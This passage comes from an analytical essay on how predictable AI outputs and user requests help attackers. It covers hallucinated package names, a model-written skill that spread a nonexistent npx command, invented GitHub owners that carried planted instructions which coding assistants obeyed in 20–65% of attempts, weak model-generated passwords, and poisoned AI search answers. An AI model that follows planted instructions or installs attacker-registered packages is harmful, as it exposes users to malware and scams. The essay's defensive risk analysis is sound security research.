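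*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) measured how often this might happen. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, and 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names they collected were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. All these models are now long out of date. The percentages also depend on how the researchers collected the names. Only 7% of the outputs contained an installation command, so most of the names probably came from follow-up questions about which packages the code or the task required.

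To test whether invented names recur, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and between two and nine times for about 15%, so 58% repeated it more than once. For 39%, it never came back. Most invented names therefore recurred either every time or never, and an attacker could tell the two kinds apart by repeating a prompt a few times.

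Every model invented package names more often as the researchers raised the setting that controls randomness. At the highest values, the open models produced more invented names than real ones. The invented names presumably also varied more, but the researchers did not test whether this made any single name less useful to an attacker.

An invented package name that recurs on one prompt may still reach few users, because other people may never ask that question. The study found 440,445 invented names, of which 205,474 were distinct, so each distinct name appeared about twice on average. Of the distinct names, 81% appeared in the output of only one model.

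### What newer models invent

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. Invented names made up 3.6–5.0% of the packages the models mentioned, and 2.2–3.4% of answers contained at least one. Churilov concludes that these models match the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from the answers themselves and did not ask follow-up questions. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, did about as well as the others, so the large gap between open and commercial models seems to have closed among leading models.

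The gap may persist among smaller models. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) notes that the small models people run on their own computers tend to invent package names more often, and that their users may not have a stronger model to check a suggestion.

Churilov's results also show that a few names account for many of the inventions. The five models had 104 invented names in common. These are under 5% of the 2,282 distinct names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). The remaining names came up fewer than twice each on average. The distribution therefore has a small head and a long tail, as assumed in the earlier model of requests.

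An attacker who owned all 104 names would appear in at most 1.4% of the five models' 199,840 answers. Real requests could give a different percentage, because a model wrote half of the test prompts from descriptions of popular packages. Registry rules also prevent attackers from registering some names. Four of the 16 npm names belong to an organisation's own namespace, where outsiders cannot publish. PyPI told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier list open to registration.

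However, the attacker can learn all this before registering anything. Churilov puts the cost of a similar survey at about $1,160, and registration is free. No one appears to have repeated the ten-run test on recent models. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the 43% is still the best available figure for recurrence, even though it comes from old models.

### Confirmed registrations are rare

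Churilov's list of shared names became public by mistake on 30 April 2026 and stayed online until November, which created a natural test of whether attackers use such lists. By 7 November, someone had registered 1 of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the study was so small that it would probably have missed a rise to anything below about 10%.

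Most of these registrations may have been innocent. Researchers sometimes register a name to keep attackers from taking it, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the packages. npm removed one of the 25 after finding malware in it, but this does not prove that the attacker got the name from a model.

Churilov also found that the models suggested 23 package names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. Some of these names may not be inventions, since a model could have learned them while the packages existed.

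Larger attacks are less clearly linked to models. Koi Security found 126 malicious npm packages, with more than 86,000 downloads, in a campaign that began in August 2025. It calls this slopsquatting because some of the names shorten those of real packages as a model might. But a person might shorten them the same way, and Koi Security reports no test in which a model suggested any of the names. Many of the other package names include a company's name, which would fit an older kind of attack that imitates companies' internal packages.

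There is also little evidence that a 2026 campaign of 846 malicious npm packages exploited names invented by coding agents. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes names that the attacker seems to have generated automatically by combining words, which doesn't require knowing what names a model would invent.

### When an invented name becomes an instruction

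A package name that a model invents only once can still reach other agents if someone saves it in a file they follow. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In October 2025, a developer published 47 skills that a model had written. Two of them included instructions to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The name looks like a blend of two real package names, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

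By January 2026, the instruction had spread to 237 repositories. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traced nearly all of them to direct copies of the original, including one translated into Japanese. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could and published an empty package. Unused packages usually get a burst of automatic downloads on the first day and then none. This one kept getting one to four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skill. The published figures cover only the first few days and do not identify who made the downloads, but the explanation is plausible.

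Copying turned a model's guess into something close to a default workflow. An agent that loads the skill will try to run the command even if its own model would not have invented the name. The tool that runs such packages asks for confirmation before installing one, but Eriksen says agents agree, as most people would.

An attacker could also write the skill. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies malicious skills that steer a model towards a package the attacker chose. This attacker needs people to install the skill, but doesn't have to find out which names models invent.

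### Guessing who owns a new project

Models also make up the addresses of repositories. To download a project from GitHub, an agent needs both its name and its owner's username, but people often give only the name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models without web access for the command to download 15 popular projects. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers for five old projects and 92.4% for ten recent ones. The researchers believe the recent projects were too new to be in the training data. Newer models will have these ten in their training data, but they should make the same mistake with projects that appear after their training.

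This attack relies on predicting both what users will request and how models will answer incorrectly. GitHub's list of trending projects shows what many people are likely to ask for. Models' wrong answers also follow patterns, and one of the most common is to give the project's name as the owner's username. An attacker can therefore register a likely username without querying a model.

An attacker can use a wrong answer only if the username in it is free to register, which was the case in 27% of answers about recent projects. Spira and colleagues also report that in 26 of 60 combinations of project and model, one address made up more than half of the answers. They argue that registering a single username would intercept most downloads in these cases. This overstates the risk, because some of the dominant answers were correct and others named an owner who already exists. For one project, Claude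 Opus 4.5 always gave Anthropic's own account.

The researchers then registered a username that models often invented for librepods, a project for using AirPods with other companies' devices. They planted hostile instructions in a repository under that username and asked six coding assistants to download the project, with 20 attempts for each setup. The whole attack succeeded in 20–65% of attempts, depending on the assistant and model.

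When Cursor's command-line tool searched the web first, 93.4% of addresses were correct, compared with 0.9% when it did not. Whether it searched depended partly on the user's wording. When the researchers told it to clone librepods (the programmers' term for downloading a repository), it searched in 95% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and never with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it to print the command instead, it searched in 10% of runs with Gemini and 80% with Claude. An attacker therefore benefits from predicting how people phrase the request as well as which project they want.

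### Which change removes the most risk

For an attacker who wants to reach one particular project, a public workflow is a better target than an invented package name. The attacker knows that the agent will read the issue, can test the attack on a copy of the workflow and can choose when to attack. An invented name may reach anyone who uses the model, but it appears in few answers, and someone still has to install the package. A hijacked workflow can also reach many people, since one at a company like Cline can deliver malware to everyone who installs its product.

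Making each project's workflow different would achieve little, because an attacker can read the new version as easily as the old one. A safer template does more, because it protects projects that adopt it without further thought. But it does not change existing copies, and the spread of react-codeshift shows how long a mistake can survive in copies. Vendors can fix shared code, such as the permission check that RyotaK bypassed, for everyone at once, but not the settings and tools that each project chose.

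Reducing the agent's permissions probably removes the most risk from these workflows, because it limits the damage when the model follows an attacker's instructions. The limits have to cover everything the agent can reach. Cline had restricted its agent's access to the repository, but this failed because the agent could still run commands and write to a cache that the release workflow trusted.

Checks on package names address a different problem, and their value depends on the list of names they accept. Checking that a package exists blocks only unregistered names, which pose little danger. The check fails as soon as an attacker registers the name, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. *PackMonitor* (2026), a tool that monitors package names as the model writes them, aims to eliminate invented names altogether, but if its list included every registered package, an attacker could add a name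 by registering it.

Giving the model information about real packages helps only partly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that it cut the share of Python package names that were invented from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Another method, which changes how the model selects words, raised the share to 32.3%.

A list of packages that an organisation has already approved would be much stronger, because registering a name does not put it on the list. The list would probably not have protected Cline by itself, because the agent in Khan's test installed a package directly from GitHub. It would have helped only if the agent could not install anything from elsewhere. For a triage agent, which rarely needs to install packages, the simpler solution is to remove that ability. A coding assistant on a developer's computer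 needs to install packages, so an approved list probably removes more risk there than any change to the template.

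## Password guessing as a comparison

Invented package names recur often enough for an attacker to prepare a list of likely ones. Attackers have guessed passwords from similar lists for decades, so password research has the best-developed theory of how predictable people's choices are. People's password habits have hardly changed, and Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *The world's most popular passwords for 2026 have been revealed* that a variant of "123456" was still the most popular password in the world.

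Attackers can guess passwords online or offline. In an online attack, they enter guesses on the login page, which usually blocks them after a few failures, so they try a few guesses on each of many accounts. In an offline attack, they have already stolen a company's file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses on their own computers as fast as the hardware allows.

### How Bonneau counted 69 million passwords

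Most early studies ran cracking software on real passwords, and the results depended heavily on the researchers' word lists. *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) instead counted how often each password occurred, which shows how well the best possible list would do. *The science of password guessing* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2012), Bonneau's summary, notes that this method needs only the counts, so the researcher never has to see a password.

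Yahoo let Bonneau run a program in front of some of its login servers for 48 hours in May 2011. When someone logged in, the program combined their password with a secret key, put the result through a hash function, and added one to the count for the resulting code. A hash function always turns the same input into the same code but is impractical to reverse. Bonneau destroyed the key before the analysis so nobody could test guesses against the codes. The program also kept separate counts for groups of users, such as those of a certain age or language, without recording which groups each person belonged to. The data covered 69.3 million users.

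### From success rates to bits

Let pᵢ be the share of accounts that use the i-th most common password. The success rate after β guesses per account is

λ(β) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β

This is the same sum as the coverage C(k) defined earlier. Bonneau also uses the reverse measure, the number of guesses needed to break a share α of accounts:

μ(α) = the smallest j for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pⱼ ≥ α

Both measures convert to bits, where n bits stand for 2ⁿ equally likely options. If N passwords were all equally common, β guesses would break a share β/N of accounts. Setting β/N equal to the measured success rate gives N = β/λ(β), so

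bits = log₂(β / λ(β))

The formula for the second measure is log₂(μ(α)/α). If ten passwords cover 1% of accounts, this gives log₂(10/0.01), or about 10 bits, so the attacker does as well as they would against 1,000 equally common passwords. In the earlier example, where 20 intents cover 10% of requests, the result is log₂(20/0.10), or about 7.6 bits. Each additional bit halves the attacker's chance of success with the same number of guesses.

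The 7.6 bits measure only how hard it is to match a request. If the system then retrieves the planted text 90% of the time and the model follows it 50% of the time, the attack succeeds on 4.5% of requests, or 8.8 bits. If the model follows it only 2% of the time, the figure rises to 13.4 bits.

Bonneau rejects two better-known measures, Shannon entropy and the average number of guesses, because they average over all accounts, whereas attackers give up on the hardest ones. When the gaming site RockYou leaked 32 million passwords in 2009, just over 20 users seemed to have long random strings as passwords. Those users alone raised the average number of guesses per account above 2¹⁰⁶, although ten guesses at each account would have opened about 2% of them. Similarly, many odd requests could make an assistant's traffic look varied even if people who ask common questions remained easy to predict.

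### What the Yahoo data showed

Bonneau reports most of these results in bits, from which the formulas give the numbers of guesses.

| Guesses per account | Share of accounts broken | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 9.1 |
| About 55,000 | 25% | 17.7 |
| About 2.1 million | 50% | 22.0 |
| About 106 million | 75% | 27.1 |

Bonneau's rule of thumb is that passwords provide about 10 bits of security against online guessing, which means that ten guesses break 1% of accounts. The measured rate was nearly twice as high. Against offline guessing, the rule of thumb is about 20 bits. (Bonneau's main figure for breaking half the accounts is 21.6 bits rather than 22.0, because it allows for attackers who stop guessing once they succeed.)

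More than half of the accounts that ten guesses break into use the most common password. Progress then slows, and breaking into half of all accounts takes nearly 40 times as many guesses as breaking into a quarter. The figures for large shares of accounts are less certain, because about 42.5% of users had a password that no one else in the sample used, and Bonneau had to estimate how common the rare passwords are with a statistical model. The figure for online guessing is more reliable, and the leaked RockYou passwords gave a similar one, 8.9 bits.

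### How little groups differed

Every group Bonneau could study chose weak passwords. Ten guesses per account would have broken into between 0.5% and 5.5% of accounts, depending on the group. Users over 55 did somewhat better than those under 25, at 9.8 bits compared with 8.7. People who had stored a payment card reached 10.5 bits against online guessing, but their passwords were no harder to guess offline. A sign-up form with a six-character minimum and a strength indicator made almost no difference to online guessing.

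The groups also chose many of the same passwords. Bonneau simulated attacks with 1,000 guesses, using either a list made for the group or a single global list. The global list did worst on Portuguese speakers, breaking 5.1% of their accounts, while a list made for them broke 11.1%. A password guesser therefore gains little more than a factor of two by studying a group. Even a list made for Vietnamese speakers broke 2.1% of French speakers' accounts, compared with 10.0% for a French list.

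Requests to assistants probably differ more between groups than passwords do, because requests depend on people's work, whereas every password has the same purpose. The difference between EchoLeak's office headings and the Enron questions also suggests this.

Language models may help with both untargeted and targeted guessing. *PassGPT+* (2026) found that a model with prior knowledge of language guessed people's passwords better than one trained only on passwords. *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025) warns that attackers could use language models to guess a particular person's password from what that person has shared publicly.

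### Refusing popular passwords

A service can reduce the attacker's success by refusing the most popular passwords. The US standards agency NIST requires this in *Authentication and Authenticator Management* (SP 800-63B-4), its current guideline for government systems. Under the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a service must compare every new password with a blocklist of common, expected or leaked ones. If the password is on the list, the service must explain the refusal and ask for another. Many services use Have I Been Pwned, which checks passwords for free against those exposed in past breaches.

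NIST also requires a limit on failed login attempts, so the blocklist needs to cover only the passwords that attackers are likely to try before reaching that limit. Much longer lists add little. In Bonneau's data, the second to tenth most common passwords together accounted for about 0.7% of accounts, so the tenth accounted for at most about 0.08%. If Yahoo had blocked the top ten, an attacker's ten best guesses would have opened at most 0.8% of accounts, rather than 1.8%. Blocking the top 1,000, which covered about 7% of accounts, would have reduced this to less than 0.06%.

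This calculation assumes that people whose first choice is refused don't all move to the same second choice. In practice, they often make small, predictable changes, such as replacing a letter with a symbol. NIST therefore requires services to help users choose a better password, and forbids rules that demand a mixture of character types.

*Popularity is everything* (Schechter, Herley and Mitzenmacher, 2010) proposed a stricter rule that would also catch popular variants: users could choose any password that was not already too common. If no password may have more than a share c of accounts, β guesses per account can break at most c × β of them. With a cap of one in a million, ten guesses would break at most 0.001% of accounts, about the same as if everyone had a random 20-bit password. On a service with 100 million users, up to 100 could share the same password.

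To enforce the cap, the service would keep several tables of counters. Each table would have its own hash function, which would assign every password to one counter in that table. When someone chose a password, the service would add one to that password's counter in each table. The lowest of those counters would be the estimate of the password's popularity. Different passwords can share a counter, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

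Schechter and colleagues wanted some of these errors, because attackers might steal the tables to find out which passwords to guess first. If 1% of unpopular passwords wrongly appeared popular, the tables could speed up an attacker's search by a factor of 100 at most. The errors would also make the service refuse a rare password sometimes. The researchers expected users to find the cap easier than complicated password rules, but did not test this.

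### Random suggestions that spread choices

Suggested prompts can make requests more alike, but research on graphical passwords shows that suggestions can also make people's choices more varied. In PassPoints, a password is a sequence of five points that the user clicks on a picture. Users tend to choose the same eye-catching spots, known as hotspots, and often click along a straight line.

In *Persuasive Cued Click-Points*, Chiasson, Stobert and colleagues (2011) tested a design that discourages both habits. The user clicks one point on each of five pictures. During password creation, the system shades each picture except for a small, randomly placed square, which covered about 4% of the picture in most of the tests. The user must click inside the square, but can press a shuffle button to move it as often as they like.

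The researchers measured the smallest share of chosen spots that accounted for half of all clicks. If every spot were equally popular, that share would be 50%. Averaged over 17 pictures, it was 8% for PassPoints, 16% for a design with five pictures but no square, and 24% with the square. The differences may be somewhat exaggerated, because the newer designs used hundreds of pictures, and hotspots are harder to detect when each picture receives fewer clicks. But Chiasson, Forget and colleagues (2009) had also found that the spatial patterns of passwords made with the square were nearly indistinguishable from those of random passwords.

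In a test on working websites, users took an average of 68 seconds to create a graphical password with suggested squares and 11 seconds to create a text password. Logging in later from home took 20 seconds with the graphical password and 6 with the text one. Users also accepted the suggested squares less readily on these sites, shuffling a median of six times per picture, compared with once in the laboratory. In a separate memory test, people recalled graphical and text passwords about equally well after two weeks.

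Chiasson and colleagues decided against steering users away from known hotspots, partly because this could create new ones. The square's random position is important because showing everyone the same square would also have created a hotspot, as fixed suggested prompts might. ByteDance's conversation starters are closer to the random square because their training rewarded variety.

### Random passwords, and passwords that only look random

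A password manager can avoid human habits by generating a random password and storing it for the user. NIST requires services to let people use these programs and allows services to assign random passwords themselves. A random string of 16 characters, each drawn from a set of 70, has about 98 bits of entropy.

Passwords written by a language model can look as random as randomly generated ones but are much easier to guess. In *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the security company Irregular reports asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model gave only 30 different passwords, and one came up 18 times. A count of the published list confirms both numbers. Raising the randomness setting to its maximum did not help much, because the same password still came up twice in ten further attempts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash repeated whole passwords far less often,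 but their passwords also followed clear patterns.

Irregular estimates that Claude's passwords have about 27 bits of entropy, compared with 98 if they were random, and that a password from GPT-5.2 has about 20, compared with 120. These are estimates of Shannon entropy, which Bonneau considers misleading for guessing. An attacker who guessed Claude's most common password would have been right 36% of the time, which is equivalent to log₂(1/0.36), or about 1.5 bits. By the same measure, the most popular Yahoo password gave 6.5 bits. However, the attacker would have to know or guess that Claude had written the password, and Irregular used the same short prompt every time.

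Developers may not know that a model wrote a password. Irregular found that some coding agents made up passwords while setting up databases, although they could have run a proper random generator. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used a random generator when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but wrote one itself when asked to "suggest" one.

GitGuardian's *The bot fingerprint detecting LLM passwords* repeated the test with 40 models and 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique, the lowest share of any model. The GPT-5 models never repeated a whole password, but they did repeat parts. GitGuardian then checked 34 million passwords exposed on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It judged that models had written about 28,000 of them, or less than 0.1%, and concluded that the problem was not widespread. The count relies on a statistical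 test that can misclassify passwords, and it covers only leaked ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Password research is a good guide to untargeted attacks on assistants if requests cluster on a few common choices as much as passwords do. But a login page can count failed guesses, whereas planted text stays in place while the user makes one request after another, and nobody notices when it fails to match. The closest equivalent to a limit on login attempts would be a limit on how many documents an outsider can add to the collection an assistant searches.

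Unlike a password, a request is also not a secret. A service can reasonably use a blocklist or popularity cap to refuse "123456", but an assistant that refused to summarise a page because the request was too popular would be useless. A low number of bits shows that people have chosen passwords badly, but for requests it may show only that many people need the same thing.

Bonneau's attacker must guess the whole password exactly, but planted text often needs only to be close to the request. Suppose an intent has ten common phrasings, each making up 0.1% of requests. An attacker who had to match the wording exactly would need ten guesses to cover 1% of requests, which gives 10 bits. If one planted text worked for all ten phrasings, one guess would cover the same 1%, which gives 6.6 bits. Counting exact wordings would therefore make requests look harder to predict than they are.

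An assistant's maker could not copy Yahoo's method directly to measure coverage, because a hash function turns two phrasings of the same request into unrelated codes. The maker would first have to group requests by meaning, and the result would depend on how broad the groups were. Clicks on fixed suggested prompts would be easier to count, since the wording is always the same. Bonneau (2015) later published the Yahoo counts in *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus*, with small changes to protect users' privacy. A company could do the same with counts of common requests.

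Random generation is the most effective remedy for predictable passwords, but it has no equivalent for requests. Any string can protect an account, so users lose almost nothing by having a random password, but they have to ask a relevant question to get the answer they need. Random suggestions could still help when people open an assistant without a particular request in mind, just as the random square worked best for people who did not care where they clicked. But suggestions won't change what someone asks if they already want to know something specific, such as the time of their next meeting.

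## Search keywords as a comparison

Searches resemble requests to an assistant more closely than passwords do, because people search for things they want to know. Many people want to know the same things on the same day, and attackers were exploiting this long before AI assistants existed by publishing pages on subjects that people were about to search for. Unlike someone guessing passwords, these attackers have to compete for visitors with every legitimate page on the subject.

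### Abuse of trending searches

*Fashion Crimes* (Moore, Leontiadis and Christin, 2011) studied trending terms, the searches whose popularity is rising fastest. Google published a list of 20 and updated it every hour, so attackers hardly needed to forecast anything. In an earlier study it cites, over 95% of the terms that manipulators targeted were on this list.

From July 2010 to April 2011, the researchers searched Google and Yahoo every four hours for each term on the list, and continued for up to three days after it dropped off. For comparison, they also searched for 495 terms that were popular all year.

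The researchers looked for malware and for sites that copy scraps of news to attract visitors to their advertisements. To find malware, they checked the results against Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, for two weeks after a term stopped trending. If Google listed a site during that time, they assumed it had been dangerous from the start. No such list existed for the ad-filled sites, so they sorted 363 sites by hand and used some of them to train a classifier, which was right about 87% of the time. The classifier considered only sites that had appeared in results for at least 20 trending terms, so it missed smaller operations. One ad-filled site had appeared for 549 terms, and a screenshot shows eight words of its article among the advertisements.

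Ad-filled sites appeared at some point for 77% of trending terms, and malware for 18%. Both were much rarer on the most popular terms. Malware appeared in the results for 38% of terms with fewer than 1,000 searches a day at their peak, compared with 6% of terms with over 100,000. For ad-filled sites, the figures were 60% and 17%. Abuse was also rarer on terms for which advertisers paid more per click, even though ad-filled sites could earn more from them. Moore and colleagues suggest that legitimate sites compete harder for valuable searches. Search engines may also police those results more closely, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

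To estimate revenue, the researchers combined each site's position in the results with an earlier finding that 43% of users click the first result and 17% the second. Ad-filled sites received about 4.3 million visits a month, worth roughly $98,000, or 2.3 cents per visit. Malware sites that Google had not yet listed received only 49,000 visits a month from trending terms, but these were worth about $61,000, or $1.25 per visit. The malware estimate assumes that the sites sold fake antivirus software, which about 2% of the people who saw it bought, for an average of $58. Both estimates leave out most costs.

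On 24 February 2011, Google announced a ranking change meant to remove low-quality sites. The researchers were already collecting data, so they could compare the months before the change with about six weeks after it.

| Ad-filled sites on trending terms | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Google's top ten results | 3.1% | 0.47% |
| Share of Yahoo's top ten results | 2.0% | 0.56% |
| Monthly visits from Google | 3.4 million | 1.8 million |
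| Monthly visits from Yahoo and Bing | 1.3 million | 1.4 million |
| Estimated monthly revenue | $106,000 | $74,000 |

The sites' share of Google's results fell by 85%, but visits from Google fell by only 47%, so the remaining sites must have ranked higher or appeared for more popular terms. The sites' share of Yahoo's results fell too, although the change was Google's, so it is hard to say how much of the drop Google caused. Moore and colleagues also warned that lower advertising income might push some operators towards malware, which earned over 50 times as much per visit.

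### Buying a place among the suggestions

Attackers can also influence what people search for. As someone types a query, a search engine suggests completions, mostly phrases that other people have searched for. Wang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Game of Missuggestions*, studied companies that sell places among these suggestions. Some pay people to search for the client's phrase by hand. The Chinese service iXiala instead had a script on about 10,000 websites that made visitors' browsers send the searches.

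The researchers bought this service from an American company that charged $370 a month. Within a month, their phrase was the first suggestion. Their website recorded an average of 5.4 visits a day from Google, most of them presumably from the company's workers. A few real searches a day may therefore be enough to move a phrase to the top, at least when it has little competition.

To measure how common this manipulation was, researchers collected 114 million pairs of a partial query and a suggestion over three months in 2017. A program flagged suggestions whose meaning did not fit the query, then checked the search results for signs of promotion. It classified 0.48% of Google's suggestions, 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's as manipulated by promoters. On Google, the manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, compared with 63 days for legitimate ones.

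The percentages are uncertain because nobody outside the search companies can confirm that a suggestion is fake. Most of the flagged suggestions named obscure products, and some may have been genuine. The researchers also started from search terms that advertisers pay a lot for, along with gambling and drug terms. All of these probably attract more manipulation than ordinary searches.

The business may be less profitable for clients than for sellers. Wang and colleagues estimate that a manipulated suggestion brings a client traffic worth $95 a month, about a quarter of what their own supplier charged. Some clients presumably earn more, because the estimate values each click at the average advertising price of $0.23, and a client selling loans or malware may make far more from each visitor.

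This is the closest older parallel to a poisoned suggested prompt. An assistant that chose its suggestions by counting what other users ask would have the same weakness. ByteDance's system relies mainly on each user's own history, but it also learns from which suggestions users engage with, and fake accounts could perhaps imitate that engagement.

A bought suggestion also moves the user to a search with less competition. In one example, Google suggested adding "StrongVault" to a search for free online backup software. The website promoting StrongVault, a program that installed adware, did not appear in the results for the original search but ranked high for the suggested one.

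### Data voids

Some search terms have little competition even without manipulation. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) apply the title phrase to search terms with little relevant material, none, or mostly bad material. One harmless example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Its search results were mostly automatically generated pages about weather and property, so anyone who published a page with the name and did a little search optimisation could probably have reached the first page of results. That placement matters because people go on to the second page for fewer than 3% of Bing queries.

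A void becomes useful to manipulators when many people suddenly search for it. Few people had looked up Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Manipulators posted claims on Twitter and Reddit that linked the town, and then the gunman, to the far-left movement Antifa. Within hours, they had influenced the first page of results and the search suggestions, and Newsweek had published a headline about the claim. Although they could not have known in advance which town would be attacked, they could expect people to search for its name and the suspect's afterward.

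Manipulators can also publish pages that use an unusual phrase, then mention it on talk radio or Wikipedia so that curious people search for it and find only those pages. Like someone who writes a pre-filled prompt, they supply both the question and the answer.

The earlier model of the odds needs correcting for competition. It used a single value of r, the chance that the system retrieves planted text, for every guess. If r differs between intents, the exposure from k guesses is

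p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₖrₖ

The attacker therefore gains most from the intents with the highest pᵢ × rᵢ, which may not be the most common ones. Suppose one intent makes up 1% of requests, but planted text has only a 5% chance of being retrieved because it competes with good documents. Another makes up only 0.2% of requests, with a 90% chance of retrieval. The first adds 0.05% to the attacker's exposure and the second adds 0.18%. Retrieval experiments have found this kind of competition among documents. Attackers also compete with one another, so tests with a single attacker can mislead, as Cui and Liu (2026) note in *Needle-in-RAG*.

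The trending-term data suggest that defenders' reaction speed also matters. Year-round popular terms sent about 4.4 million visits a month to malware sites, over 20 times as many as trending terms did. But Safe Browsing had already listed the site in more than 99% of these visits, compared with 76% for trending terms. This left about 28,000 visits a month to unlisted malware sites from popular terms and 49,000 from trending terms, even though the researchers tracked more popular terms than trending ones at any time. Attackers therefore do best by targeting searches that they can predict and that others serve or police badly.

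### Planted answers in AI products

Questions about customer service fit this description. In 2025, Alex Rivlin needed to book a shuttle to a cruise ship. According to The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he searched Google for Royal Caribbean's phone number and called the one highlighted in the AI Overview, the AI-written answer above some search results. The person who answered knew the company's shuttle prices and pickup points in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two more false charges appeared the next day. He then cancelled the card and got the money back.

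Scammers usually set this up by posting their number on review sites and message boards as if it belonged to a company. The Washington Post found that Google and ChatGPT also gave the number Rivlin had called as the contact for other cruise lines. The scammers didn't need to know anything about Rivlin, because every large company has customers who want to phone it, and scammers can reuse the same text for each company by changing the name.

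Royal Caribbean says it shows its real customer service number on its website and in its app, although Rivlin could not find it in the app. According to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, he searched for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa". Official pages may not have matched wording this specific as well as the scammers' posts did. Google told The Washington Post that its AI answers work well for common types of search and that it was working on rarer ones like these.

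Android Authority describes a similar case, in which a user asked Google how to fix a misspelled name on a Southwest booking and got a scammer's number. Another scammer posed as the support line of Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service that offers support only by chat. Customers will predictably look for a phone number, and a fake one has no real one to compete with. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often such answers appear.

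Journalists have tested how easily someone can fill a void on purpose. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, Germain (2026) describes spending 20 minutes on an article for his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the ranking when asked about it, though Claude did not. The assistants sometimes suggested that the ranking might be a joke, but seemed to do so less after he added to the article that it wasn't satire.

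The test is weak evidence about the questions people really ask. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that search interest in the subject was a flat line. In the formula, rᵢ was high but pᵢ was almost zero. Germain also reviewed dozens of cases in which businesses and others had influenced AI answers, including answers about health and personal finance. These cases are better evidence of real harm.

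Later tests suggest that competition protects AI answers as well. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but most of the researchers' posts on other topics had no such effect. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that in a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Such stories attract fact-checks, which chatbots can use as sources.

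However, good material does not always help. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published corrections.

Google's spam policy now forbids attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* reports that Google began enforcing this with a June 2026 update, and describes Cornell Tech research in which a single planted comment could change what an AI recommends. Planted comments may be harder to stop than the ad-filled sites of 2011. Google could push those sites down its rankings without losing anything useful, but a false phone number in a forum or review sits among genuine posts.

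Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages from a data void achieves little because new ones replace them, so someone has to publish good material instead. This can take little work when the question is foreseeable. Swiggy, for example, could publish a page stating that Instamart has no phone line. Two search specialists told The Washington Post that Google should take business numbers only from its databases of checked information. Google could do this because it can foresee the question as easily as a scammer can.

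### The searches that assistants write

An attacker who targets an assistant's web search has to match the query that the assistant writes, which may differ from the user's request. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 real requests to ChatGPT. ChatGPT searched the web for 20 of them and sent 42 queries, about two per request. It searched for 18 of the 23 commercial requests, such as those for product advice, but only 2 of the 55 that asked for information.

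In one published example, the assistant turned a request for a new mascara into two searches, one on how to choose a mascara and one for the best ones. In another, a request for a single accounting program led to searches for the best accounting software for small businesses and for the key features of such software. At least one query in each of the three published examples contained "best", which suggests that an attacker could guess the form of some queries. But the assistant also added conditions that were not in the quoted requests, such as "small business" or "open source".

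Three chosen examples cannot show how regular the queries are, and 80 requests from four industries are a small sample. Tannenbaum also works for a company that sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers. The study does not report how often the same request leads to the same queries, or whether different wordings lead to similar ones. At least some queries change from one run to the next. In a larger dataset of 17,480 answers from GPT models, the models' queries named the company under study in only 187 cases, and for 81 combinations of company and request, they did so in some runs but not in others.

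Assistants may be easier to target than human searchers. An assistant may rewrite many differently worded requests into the same query. An attacker can also give the assistant likely requests and record the queries it sends, as Tannenbaum's company did, whereas other people's searches are mostly private. When an assistant sends two queries for one request, a planted page also has two chances to appear.

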